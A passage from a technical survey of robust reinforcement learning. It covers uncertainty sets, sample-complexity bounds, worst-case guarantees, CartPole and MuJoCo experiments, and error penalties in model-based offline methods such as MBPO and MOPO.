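where g is the cap on the next-state values. For a fixed cap, the bracket is an ordinary average, so samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The best cap is the value that the next state falls below with probability about 1−ρ. It differs between state-action pairs, but a second function g(s,a) can learn it from the same data.

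Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, build an online algorithm on this idea. It learns by acting in the nominal environment, without a stored data set or a simulator that can start in any state. At each episode it takes these steps:

1. Among the value functions that still fit the data, pick the one that promises the highest robust value from the starting state.
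2. Run the best policy under that function for one episode and add the transitions to the data.
3. For each candidate value function, fit the function g and compute how badly the candidate violates the robust Bellman equation. Discard candidates with errors well above the smallest.

For episodes of H steps, the number of samples needed for accuracy τ grows like

$$\frac{H^5\,\min\{H,1/\rho\}^2\; d\,\log(|F||G|)}{\tau^2},$$

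where F and G are the sets of candidate functions for the values and the caps. The number d, the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension, measures in how many successive situations a candidate can have a large error that earlier data didn't reveal. With H = 100, the squared minimum is 100 at a radius of 0.1 but 10,000 at a very small radius. A larger radius makes learning easier because disturbances shorten the effective horizon.

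Both d and the logarithm can grow with the number of states, although the formula has no separate term for it. For a plain table, both are proportional to the number of state-action pairs. The theorem also requires that a robust Bellman update of any function in F stay in F, and that G be able to represent nearly optimal caps. A neural network may not satisfy the first condition, even if it fits the final value function well.

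In online learning with a TV set, the adversary may also send the process to a state that the nominal environment never reaches. The learner can't discover the value of such a state by acting, so the number of samples it needs can grow exponentially. Ghosh and colleagues therefore assume that there are failure states, which earn 0 and can't be left, so the learner knows their value without visiting them. The failed machine fits this assumption only if it can't be repaired.

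The paper also gives a bound for KL sets, but that bound can't be correct at small radii. It is proportional to the square of the radius, so it approaches 0 as the set shrinks to the nominal model, even though ordinary learning in that model still takes samples. The paper's comparison also lists a lower bound that grows as the radius shrinks.

### Changing the physics of CartPole

Ghosh and colleagues test a neural-network version with a TV uncertainty set on CartPole, a standard task in which a cart is pushed left or right to keep a pole upright. Each step earns a reward of 1, up to a total of 500. They train in the nominal environment for 500 episodes, with three random seeds, and evaluate each policy over 20 episodes per setting. They compare their method with DQN, a standard neural-network form of Q-learning, and two versions of GOLF, an optimistic value-learning method.

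| Change at test time | Training radius | Result of the robust method | TV distance from the nominal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random action with probability 0.3 to 1 | 0.6 | 30–60% above DQN at moderate noise | At most 0.5 |
| Force reduced by 40–80% | 0.5 | 150–400, against under about 260 for DQN and 60–380 for GOLF | 1 |
| Pole length between 25% and 200% | 0.5 | Near 500, against 330–480 for the best other method | 1 |

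The last column follows from CartPole's deterministic dynamics, in which each state and action lead to only one next state. A random action is the intended one half the time, so even completely random control moves only half the probability, which is within the training radius. But a weaker push or a different pole changes the next state slightly at almost every step, which makes the TV distance 1, as with the robot that stops one centimetre short. The force and pole tests are therefore outside the uncertainty set, and the robust value gives no guarantee for them.

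At the nominal pole length, the robust policy still scores close to 500, with no visible loss. The action and force sweeps leave out the nominal setting. The researchers tried six radii and three values of a slack parameter, and report one combination for random actions and another for the force and pole changes. With only three seeds, this selection could explain part of the advantage over methods without these parameters.

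The theory also does not fully explain the result. In a deterministic CartPole where a fallen pole is worth 0, a TV radius of ρ multiplies the value of every next state by 1−ρ. This is the same as lowering the discount factor, and maximising the discounted reward still means staying upright for as long as possible. So at any radius below 1, all policies that never drop the nominal pole are tied, and exact TV-robust planning does not favour the one that works best with a longer pole.

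The published pseudocode doesn't perform the exact TV update either. It adds a correction of max{g − v, 0} − (1−ρ)g to the value v of the next state, and trains g to bring the correction close to 0. With zero slack, which worked best for random actions, g = 0 achieves this for any non-negative v, and the update is then an ordinary Q-learning step. The code also keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate, which makes it more cautious than a standard DQN. The higher scores may be real, but the experiments don't show that the TV set caused them.

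This may also explain why, at radius 0.6, the neural network earned two to five times as much reward under moderate action noise as OPROVI-TV, a tabular algorithm for TV-robust planning. Ghosh and colleagues treat the tabular method as a near-ideal reference, but a method that approximated the same solution should not beat it by so much. Differences in how the two methods represent the continuous state could also contribute.

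### Building the set from simulators

If the engineers expect the pole length to change, they can include other pole lengths in the uncertainty set. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues did this for nine simulated control tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019). They modified MPO, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. Each uncertainty set contained three versions of the simulator, for example with three different pole lengths.

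The robust agent acts only in the nominal simulator, but for each recorded state and action it also computes the next state in the three modified simulators. Its critic uses the lowest of the resulting values. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, so the same method works with other critics. A soft-robust version uses the average of the three instead.

This update lets the adversary pick a different pole length at every step, which gives it more freedom than three fixed poles would. Likewise, the soft-robust average describes a pole whose length keeps changing at random, rather than one whose length is fixed but unknown.

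Mankowitz and colleagues tested the policies on three settings per task that were absent from training, with five training runs of 30,000 episodes each. Both robust versions outperformed ordinary MPO across the nine tasks. The worst-case guarantee doesn't strictly cover the test settings, because they weren't among the three training simulators, but they vary the same physical quantity. The robust agents also saw more next states than the ordinary one. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers gave the ordinary agent many more samples and more varied ones, and it still did worse. The robust method also outperformed domain randomisation, in which an agent trains in many randomly varied simulators.

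The 2019 experiments are better evidence for robustness to changed physics than the CartPole tests, because their training set includes the kind of change being tested. This robustness depends on the engineers guessing which quantity will change, so a policy trained on three pole lengths has no performance guarantee on a slippery track.

Some papers use "robustness" in a different sense, to mean that a learning algorithm tolerates different environments. Eshwar, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Policy Iteration*, halve or double the gravity, cart mass or pole mass in CartPole and a similar task, and train a new policy in each variant with ten seeds. Their method still learns quickly without retuning. But no policy is tested outside the environment it was trained in, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer loss.

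### Attacks on what the agent observes

A policy can also fail because its sensors give false readings, even if the environment behaves exactly as in training. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) train policies against an adversary that can shift each observed quantity by a limited amount but can't change the transition kernel. False observations do harm only through their effect on the policy's actions, so training can reduce the harm by making the policy less sensitive to them.

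The Advis method reuses trajectories from ordinary training. It computes bounds on how far the allowed observation errors can move the policy's output. It uses these bounds to derive pessimistic action probabilities, which are low for actions that turned out better than average and high for those that turned out worse. It then reweights each trajectory by the ratio of the pessimistic to the original probabilities and adds a penalty based on the reweighted return. The method needs no extra runs or second network.

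Each weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so it can become extreme. A ratio of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a weight of 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 gives almost 14,000. Advis limits the problem with short trajectory windows, normalised weights and an attack size that grows gradually during training. The claim that some versions of the estimate are unbiased is doubtful, because the pessimistic probability of each action is calculated under a different attack. These probabilities need not sum to 1, so they may not describe any policy that an attacker could produce.

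Andam and colleagues trained every method with three seeds on three MuJoCo tasks and tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. The table lists the reward without an attack, then under the strongest attack.

| Task | Advis | Best other method under attack | Best method without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 / 4,111 | Radial: 4,054 / 4,028 | WocaR-RL: 5,666 / −89 |
| Hopper | 2,600 / 1,569 | SA-Reg: 3,555 / 1,129 | SA-Reg: 3,555 / 1,129 |
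| Walker2d | 4,627 / 2,155 | PA-ATLA: 5,781 / 1,624 | WocaR-RL: 6,403 / 185 |

Without an attack, Advis earns 16–28% less reward than the best of the other robust methods. Its lead under attack is small on HalfCheetah, and on Walker2d the standard deviation is 1,463, so three seeds are too few to rank the methods reliably.

Andam and colleagues ran 432 configurations of one attack against six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% for each defence. An agent can therefore appear robust because the testers tried attacks that work on other agents. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-RL scored 401 under the strongest attack of one type but −89 under the strongest of another. Tests of changed dynamics carry a similar risk, because a policy tested at three pole lengths may fail at a length that was not tested.

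## How large should the uncertainty set be, and what does robustness cost?

A robust plan's guarantee holds only if the uncertainty set contains the true kernel. A larger set is more likely to contain it, but makes the planner give up reward to guard against errors that may never occur. Ghosh and colleagues chose their radius by trying six values. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) remark in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* that researchers often hand-pick the set as a small ball around the nominal kernel. When the nominal model comes from recorded transitions, the radius can be calculated statistically instead.

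### A radius from data

Suppose engineers have recorded n transitions from one state-action pair with k possible next states. They use the observed frequencies $\hat p$ as the nominal row, and the true row is p. The L1 distance between the two is twice the largest amount by which $\hat p$ overstates the probability of any set of next states. For one such set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an overstatement of r/2 or more to $e^{-nr^2/2}$. There are 2^k − 2 sets to check, because the two rows always agree on the empty set and on the full one. Adding up the chances gives an inequality that Weissman and co-authors published in 2003:

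$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p - p\|_1 \ge r\big) \;\le\; (2^k-2)\,e^{-nr^2/2}.$$

If the engineers accept a failure chance of η, they can set the right-hand side equal to η and solve for the radius:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{2^k-2}{\eta}}.$$

With 10 next states, 1,000 samples and η = 0.05, the fraction is 1,022/0.05 = 20,440 and its logarithm is 9.93, so the L1 radius is √(0.002 × 9.93) ≈ 0.14, or 0.07 in TV. Four times as much data would halve the radius.

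The radius grows roughly with the square root of k/n. If any of 1,000 states could come next, the same 1,000 samples would give a TV radius of 0.59. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, prove a tighter inequality for rows with many outcomes, but here it lowers the radius only to 0.54. By their simplified formulas, the improvement starts when k exceeds about 0.8n, where the TV radius is already above 0.5.

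The formula also gives the same radius whatever outcomes were observed. Suppose only fast mode can fail, and the operator sees no failure in a test of 1,000 fast steps. With two possible next states, the TV radius is 0.043, and at γ = 0.9 the robust value of fast mode is 7.21. But if the failure probability were above 0.003, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 steps would be less than 5%. Using 0.003 as the upper limit on the failure probability raises the robust value to 9.74. The robust plan uses fast mode instead of slow mode after 39 failure-free steps with this exact calculation, but only after 337 with the L1 formula.

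### Many rows at once

A 5% failure chance per row is too high for a whole model, because with 1,000 state-action pairs, about 50 of the balls could miss their true rows. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so that each pair gets a failure chance of 0.05/1,000 and all the balls contain their true rows with probability at least 95%. The radius grows slowly with the number of pairs because it depends on that number only through a logarithm. In the example with 10 next states, the TV radius rises from 0.070 to 0.092 for 1,000 pairs and to 0.109 for a million.

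An algorithm that checks its data repeatedly and stops when the uncertainty set looks small enough is more likely to end with a set that excludes the true model. He and Parker therefore allot a separate failure probability to every pair and every visit count. For example, count n could get a share of 1/(n(n+1)), since these shares sum to 1. The radius for 1,000 pairs and 1,000 samples per pair would then be 0.124.

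None of these corrections helps if the simulator is structurally wrong, for example because it leaves out machine failures. In the example with 10 next states, a million samples per pair would shrink the TV radius to 0.0022, but the ball would be centred on the simulator's row. If the real machine fails in 10% of fast steps, the true row lies far outside that ball, and more simulation only makes the engineers more confident in the wrong model. Old records have the same problem if the environment has changed since they were collected. He and Parker avoid part of this problem by assuming that the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible.

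If the engineers can bound the simulator's own total variation (TV) error by β, the triangle inequality justifies setting the uncertainty set's radius to β plus the sampling radius. They have to get β from trials in the real environment or from knowledge of what the simulator omits.

### A guaranteed floor

Once the set contains the true kernel P′, the guarantee takes one line to prove. The robust value of a policy is its minimum over the kernels in the set $\mathcal{U}$, and P′ is one of those kernels, so

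$$V^\pi_{P'}(s) \;\ge\; \min_{K\in\,\mathcal{U}} V^\pi_K(s).$$

Because the inequality holds for all policies at once, engineers can choose a policy after looking at the data without increasing the chance that the inequality fails. They can also certify an ordinary policy by computing its robust value. For example, if the machine's failure probability in fast mode is at most 0.05, the ordinary plan to run fast has a value of at least 6.90.

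For a rectangular set, the guaranteed value falls gradually if the true model lies slightly outside the set. If every row of the true model is within TV distance β of a row in the set, the policy earns at least its robust value minus B(β), where B is Lobel and Parr's fixed-policy bound for equal rewards. If the true failure probability is 0.06, then β = 0.01 and B(β) = 0.83, so the guaranteed value drops to 6.07, while the policy actually earns 6.49.

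*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015) applies the certificate to deciding whether to replace a policy already in use. Its method computes the robust policy and deploys it only if its robust value exceeds the old policy's actual return. The deployed policy is never worse than the old one as long as the uncertainty set contains the true kernel, but the test can reject obvious improvements. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) describes a case in which the test rejects even the optimal policy.

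The same effect can occur with the machine. Suppose a new start-up procedure earns 1 instead of 0.5 in the first step, and the machine then runs in fast mode with a failure probability between 0 and 0.1. If the machine never fails, the old procedure earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5. The new one has a robust value of 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74, so it fails the test, although it earns 0.5 more under every kernel in the set. The remedy proposed in 2016 is to compare both policies under the same kernel and maximise the smallest difference between them.

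### Does worst-case planning lose less?

A floor limits how little the policy can earn, not how far it falls short of the best policy for the true environment. To bound that loss, take a TV ball of radius δ around the nominal kernel and assume that it contains P′. Let $\pi_R$ be the robust policy, π* the policy that is optimal under P′, and P″ the kernel in the ball that is worst for π*. Then

$$V^{\pi_R}_{P'} \;\ge\; \min_{K} V^{\pi_R}_{K} \;\ge\; \min_{K} V^{\pi^*}_{K} \;=\; V^{\pi^*}_{P''} \;\ge\; V^{*}_{P'} - B(2\delta).$$

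The first step is the certificate, and the second holds because $\pi_R$ has the highest robust value of all policies. For the last step, P′ and P″ are each within δ of the nominal kernel, so they are within 2δ of each other. The robust policy therefore loses at most B(2δ), while the nominal policy loses at most 2B(δ), as the earlier transfer bound showed. At γ = 0.9 the two guarantees are:

| TV radius δ | Robust policy, B(2δ) | Nominal policy, 2B(δ) |
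|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.177 | 0.178 |
| 0.01 | 1.53 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 6.43 | 9.47 |

The robust guarantee is better at large radii because B flattens as the error grows. At small radii, both guarantees are about 2γδ/(1−γ)². Worst-case planning raises the worst-case value, but by this argument it doesn't improve the order of the worst-case loss. For an ε-contamination set, any two kernels in the set are at most ε apart instead of 2ε, so the same proof gives B(ε) for the robust policy, which improves the constant but not the growth with the horizon.

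For the machine, worst-case planning has a larger worst-case loss than nominal planning. If the uncertainty set contains every failure probability from 0 to 0.1 in fast mode, and slow mode is known to be safe, the robust policy runs slow and the nominal policy runs fast.

| True failure probability | Robust policy earns | Nominal policy earns | Robust loss | Nominal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
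| 0.05 | 6 | 6.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.26 | 0 | 0.74 |

Running slow raises the worst-case value from 5.26 to 6, but earns up to 4 less than running fast if the nominal model is right. An operator who must earn at least 6 should run slow. One who wants to stay close to the best attainable value should run fast, which never falls more than 0.74 short of it.

### How far robust values fall below ordinary ones

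Neufeld and Sester (2024), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision Problems*, bound the price for sets that measure distance between states. They compare the optimal value in the true environment with the optimal robust value $V_{\mathrm{rob}}$ for a Wasserstein ball of radius W around the nominal kernel. With their double sum written as a fraction, the result is

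$$0 \;\le\; V^*_{P'}(s) - V_{\mathrm{rob}}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2(1+\gamma)\,L_r\,W}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L_P)}.$$

The theorem requires the ball to contain the true kernel and the nominal kernel to be continuous. L_r and L_P are the constants from the earlier Wasserstein bound, but both now also cover changes in the action, and L_r covers changes in the next state as well. L_P is a constant of the true kernel, and γL_P must again be below 1. Unbounded rewards require further conditions on the nominal kernel and the discount factor.

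Like the 2δ above, the factor of 2 appears because another kernel in the ball can be 2W from the true one. If the nominal kernel is the true one, the factor disappears. The robust policy's true value is at least its robust value, so the formula also bounds that policy's loss.

If the nominal kernel is true for the robot that halves its distance to the charger, and the adversary can shift each landing point by up to one centimetre, the robust value starting from the charger is 0.164 below the ordinary one. The bound on this gap is 0.345. It is about twice as large because it also covers rewards that depend on the next state, which requires a factor of 1 + γ. This robot's reward doesn't depend on the next state, so a factor of γ would be enough.

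Neufeld and Sester's example is a betting game. An agent tosses ten fair coins at each step and can bet that the next number of heads will be higher or lower than the last. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and a tie or no bet pays nothing. Here L_r = 1, and L_P = 0 because each toss is independent of earlier ones. When γ = 0.45 and the nominal kernel is the true one, the bound is 2.64 times the radius. Neufeld and Sester compute the real gap with a robust form of Q-learning and plot it against the bound for different starting numbers of heads.

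The bound is informative only for small radii in this game. An agent can always decline to bet, so the robust value is never below 0 and the gap can't exceed the ordinary value. The ordinary value is 1.38 after a toss with no heads and 0.38 after five heads. The bound exceeds these values when the radius is above 0.52 and 0.15 heads, respectively.

The formula doesn't contain the starting state or the dimension of the state space. The dimension still matters if the radius is estimated from samples, because in high dimensions the Wasserstein distance between the empirical and true distributions shrinks slowly as the sample grows.

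### When a robust policy needs fewer samples

Robustness could also be expensive in data. Shi and colleagues study a learner with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any requested state and action. The learner draws the same number of samples for every pair, estimates the nominal kernel from the frequencies and runs robust value iteration on the estimate. The question is how many samples it needs to find a policy with a robust value within τ of the best. For S states, A actions and a TV ball of radius δ, the answer for small τ, up to constants and logarithms, is

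$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\max\{1-\gamma,\;\delta\}\;\tau^2}.$$

Earlier upper bounds grew with the square of the number of states. Shi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on their rate, except possibly at radii very close to 1. For previously collected data, if every state-action pair makes up at least a share μ of the data set, 1/μ replaces SA, the number of pairs, in the rate.

Ordinary learning requires on the order of SA/((1−γ)³τ²) samples. Learning a robust policy requires about the same number when the radius δ is below about 1−γ, and fewer by a factor of δ/(1−γ) when the radius is larger. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the robust policy requires about a tenth of the samples.

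The reason is easiest to see when every row of the transition matrix has contamination ε, which has the same effect on planning as lowering the discount factor to γ(1−ε). At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 9.2, a factor of 10.9. The number of samples needed at the ordinary rate grows with the cube of the horizon, so it falls by a factor of 10.9³. Part of this reduction is lost because the process restarts from the worst state after each disturbance, so an error in the shorter problem can count 10.9 times in the robust value. The learner therefore has to solve the shorter problem 10.9 times more accurately, which takes 10.9² times as many samples. Overall, the number of samples falls by a factor of 10.9.

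In a TV ball, the saving comes from the span. From any state, the adversary can send a share δ of the probability to the worst state. If D is the span of a policy's robust value function, the best state is worth at most one reward plus γ times a mixture with weight δ on the worst state. Subtracting the worst value from both sides gives D ≤ 1 + γ(1−δ)D, and so

$$D \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

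At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, the span is at most 9.2 instead of 100. Shi and colleagues state a slightly looser bound, 1/(γ max{1−γ, δ}). A smaller span means less random variation in the value of the next state. Their proof shows that the error in the robust value estimated from n samples per state-action pair is of order √D/((1−γ)√n). Setting this equal to τ and solving for n gives the rate above.

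Wang shows that the worst-case average computed from n samples has a mean error of at most D/(2√n), however many next states there are, so the learner doesn't need to know whole rows accurately to compute it. For n = 1,000, this bound is 0.016 times the span. With the same n and 1,000 possible next states, a bound based on the L1 radius would be 0.59 times the span.

A large radius also helps when several players act at once, though the benefit is limited. The usual method estimates a row for every joint action, and five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. The bound for Wang's algorithm depends on the size of only the largest individual action set, but it contains higher powers of the horizon H, 1/τ (where τ is the accuracy) and D = min{H, 1/δ}. It is smaller than the usual method's bound only if the number of joint actions, divided by the size of the largest individual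 action set, exceeds H²D³/τ². With H = 10, a radius of δ = 0.2 and τ = 1, this requires at least six players with ten actions each.

When the total variation (TV) radius is 1, a single learner needs no transition data. The adversary ignores the nominal transition probabilities, so the learner only has to pick the action with the highest immediate reward.

### When it needs more

The result depends on the shape of the set. A chi-squared ball of radius t contains every row q for which

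$$\sum_{s'} p(s')\Big(1-\frac{q(s')}{p(s')}\Big)^2 \;\le\; t,$$

where p is the nominal row and q gives no probability to outcomes that p rules out. Shi and colleagues prove that SA(1+t)/((1−γ)⁴τ²) samples are enough. At a radius of about 1 no method can do better, so robust learning then takes 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times as many. For radii above about 1/(1−γ)³ the requirement also exceeds the ordinary one and grows in proportion to t.

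The extra samples are needed to estimate the probabilities of rare events. If fast mode fails with nominal probability p, the worst failure probability in the ball is p + √(t·p(1−p)). At t = 1 this is 0.11 for p = 0.01 and 0.16 for p = 0.02, so an error of 0.01 in estimating p grows to 0.05. In a TV ball it would stay 0.01. A learner who draws 100 samples at p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The estimated ball then contains only the row that never fails. If slow mode is safe, the learner picks fast mode at γ = 0.9 and estimates its value at 10, although fast mode's robust value is 5.04.

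KL balls have the same weakness. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds for every radius t. The rates depend on p_min, the smallest positive probability in the nominal kernel.

- If t is at most (1−γ)² and at most p_min, the ordinary rate is enough.
- If t lies between 1−γ and log(1/p_min), every method needs at least the ordinary rate multiplied by the largest of 1, te^t/(1−γ) and t²(1−γ)/p_min.
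- If t is at least log(1/p_min), the adversary can put all the probability on the worst possible next state. The learner then only has to find out which next states are possible, which takes about SA/p_min samples whatever the target accuracy.

At γ = 0.99 and p_min = 0.01, the ordinary rate applies up to a radius of t = 0.0001. At t = 1, the lower bound is about 270 times the ordinary rate. Above t = 4.6, roughly 100 samples per state-action pair are enough, far fewer than in ordinary learning. However, the resulting policy is optimized as if every possible accident were certain.

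Between these ranges, the number of samples needed can still be uncertain by a large factor. With γ = 0.99, p_min = 0.0001 and t = 0.01, the upper and lower bounds in the tables of Wang and colleagues differ by a factor of about 1,000, although their introduction puts the largest gap at about 100 for these values. Wang and colleagues also describe the chi-squared upper bound as falling to the ordinary rate at small radii, but the theorem of Shi and colleagues keeps the factor 1/(1−γ)⁴ at every radius. That analysis therefore leaves open whether learning with a small chi-squared ball needs more samples than ordinary learning.

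## Can the error bound itself be used as a training penalty?

A robust planner has to solve a worst-case problem at every state and action. A simpler approach is to estimate how wrong the model is at each state-action pair, subtract a matching penalty from the reward, and train a policy in the model as usual. The penalty differs between actions, so unlike a uniform allowance for error, it can change which policy looks best.

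### From the identity to a penalty

The exact identity for a fixed policy expresses the loss as discounted visits multiplied by one-step errors. Let d(s,a) be the expected discounted number of visits to a state-action pair in the nominal model, and let V′ be the policy's value function in the true environment. Moving the loss inside the sum over visits gives

$$V'(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\Big[R(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s,a)-P'(s'|s,a)\big)V'(s')\Big].$$

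The planner doesn't know V′, but with rewards in [0,1] its span is at most 1/(1−γ). Suppose u(s,a) is at least the TV error of the model at every pair. Then

$$V'(s_0) \;\ge\; \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\big[R(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The right-hand side is the policy's value in the nominal model with the reward R − λu, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. Errors at state-action pairs the policy never visits in the model don't affect the bound. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) bases its method on this bound. Its penalty is twice as large for rewards in [0,1], because it multiplies the L1 distance by the sup-norm.

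For the machine at γ = 0.9, λ is 9. Suppose fast mode fails with probability 0.05 and the planner's error estimate is exactly 0.05. The penalised reward of fast mode is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which gives a value of 5.5. Slow mode has no error and keeps its value of 6, so the penalised planner chooses slow mode. But fast mode is actually worth 6.90, so the operator loses 0.90 even though the error estimate is exact. A robust planner with the same information would choose fast mode.

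The penalty is too large because it is calculated as if a failure reduced the value by 10, the largest possible amount, when the actual reduction is 6.90. With the correct figure, the penalty would be 0.31 per step and the bound would be exact. With the larger penalty, the planner stops using fast mode at an error of 0.044 instead of 0.074.

Yu and colleagues also compare the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy π. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of the error estimates that π collects in the model. The penalised value of $\hat\pi$ is at least that of π, which is π's model value minus λU(π). The model value is in turn at least π's true value minus λU(π). Hence

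$$V^{\hat\pi}_{P'}(s_0) \;\ge\; V^{\pi}_{P'}(s_0) - 2\lambda\,U(\pi).$$

The penalised policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate. For the machine, comparing the penalised policy with always running fast gives a useless guarantee of 6.90 − 2 × 9 × 0.5 = −2.1, but comparing it with always running slow gives 6. A model learned from records should be most accurate along the paths taken by the policy that produced those records, so Yu and colleagues expect the new policy to do at least about as well as the old one.

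### The case for short rollouts

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues used a TV bound to decide how long to trust a learned model. Their method, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), collects real experience, fits a model to it, and trains the policy on short simulated runs called rollouts. Each rollout starts from a state recorded in the real environment and lasts k steps.

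The bound on the difference between true and simulated returns depends on two errors. Let ε_m be the model's TV error on the recorded data, averaged over states at each time step and then maximised over time steps. Let ε_π be the largest TV distance between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. For rewards of at most 1 in absolute value, lengthening the rollouts from k to k+1 steps changes the worst-case allowance by

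$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\big(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi - \gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi\big).$$

This is positive for every k, so the guarantee is best at k = 0, where the model isn't used at all, as Janner and colleagues point out.

The term 2ε_π is a worst-case assumption about how much less accurate the model becomes as the policy moves away from the data. Janner and colleagues therefore trained a model on one policy's data, kept improving the policy, and measured the model's loss on data from each new version. The loss rose as the policy changed, but more slowly when the model had more training data.

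The model's error under the new policy, ε_m′, replaces ε_m + 2ε_π in the formula. After k steps, another step improves the guarantee if ε_m′ < γ^k ε_π. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 0.05, 11 steps for an error of 0.09, and 0 for an error of 0.1 or more.

The theoretical case for using the model therefore rests entirely on measured generalisation, but the measured quantity isn't TV distance. MuJoCo's control tasks are deterministic and the model predicts a Gaussian distribution, so the TV distance between the prediction and the true next state is always 1. With ε_m′ = 1, even the refined bound is best at k = 0. The practical algorithm also doesn't compute k from the bound or subtract a penalty.

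The experiments support short rollouts more directly. On the Ant task, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 steps as soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method, did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 to 15 steps, but single-step rollouts gave much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

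Later tests showed that these results depend on the benchmark. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) applied MBPO with the same settings to 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. On seven of them, the trained policy did no better than a randomly initialized one.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failures to two choices in how MBPO trains its model. The network predicts rewards and changes in state together, and when their scales differ, it can learn to predict rewards near zero. Predicting changes in state instead of the next state also made the model less certain.

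Correcting both choices let MBPO outperform SAC in five of the seven tasks. The failing runs already used single-step rollouts, so shortening the rollouts could not have helped. Two related algorithms that filter, penalise or reject uncertain model data failed in the same way until they received the same correction.

### Penalties for offline learning

In offline learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recorded transitions and can't correct its model with new experience, so the policy may learn to seek out states where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. MOPO combines MBPO with the penalised reward. It trains several neural networks separately, each predicting a mean and a spread for the next state and reward, and uses the largest predicted spread as u(s,a).

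Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. They also treat λ as a setting to tune, because the theoretical value applies only if u is a valid upper bound.

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 data sets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline learning. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, MOPO averaged 36.7 and MBPO, which has no penalty, averaged 23.5. They also relabelled recordings of a running robot with rewards for jumping. MOPO then got a total reward of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best run in the data.

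One D4RL result conflicts with what the theory predicts. On a Hopper data set that mixes expert and weaker runs, a policy trained only to copy the recorded actions scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7. The copying policy should stay where the model is accurate, so MOPO's guarantee should rule out such a large gap. Either the error estimate was not a small and valid bound on this data set, or training didn't find the best penalised policy.

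Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, raised the score on this data set to 105.8 with the same kind of penalty. They used rollouts of 43 steps and a penalty weight of 39, while the original experiments had tried only 1 and 5 for each setting. Over all 12 data sets, tuning the weight, rollout length, number of models and type of penalty raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2.

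### How good are the error estimates?

The lower bound holds only if u is at least as large as the true error. As with the chi-squared ball, a short record without failures can lead to an underestimate of the risk. Every network in the ensemble may predict that the machine never fails, so the networks don't disagree and their predictions have almost no spread. The penalty is then close to 0, and the supposed lower bound on the value of fast mode is about 10, although the true value is 6.90 for a failure probability of 0.05.

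For a table of transition frequencies, the L1 radius from the previous section gives a u that is valid with a known probability. But the penalised planner is more cautious than a robust planner that uses the same radius. When the bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, the penalised planner switches to fast mode after 934 failure-free steps, compared with 337 for the robust planner. Neural networks have no comparably simple bound.

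Lu and colleagues measured how closely several estimates track the true error. They trained policies without a penalty, picked those that exploited the model most, and replayed their simulated steps in the true environment. They also tested each model on data sets that other policies had collected. The table shows rank correlations between the estimates and the squared error of the predicted next state. A correlation of 1 means that both put the predictions in the same order.

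| Estimate | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation combines disagreement between the networks with their predicted spread. It does best in every column, but on HalfCheetah it is much weaker for policies that exploit the model, where a penalty matters most. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting such errors needs further work.

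Even a perfect rank correlation between the error estimate u and the true error wouldn't prove that u is an upper bound. Dividing u by 1,000 leaves the correlation unchanged but can make the penalty far too small. A larger penalty coefficient λ can compensate, but choosing it requires some knowledge of the true error.

### Do newer methods still need a penalty?

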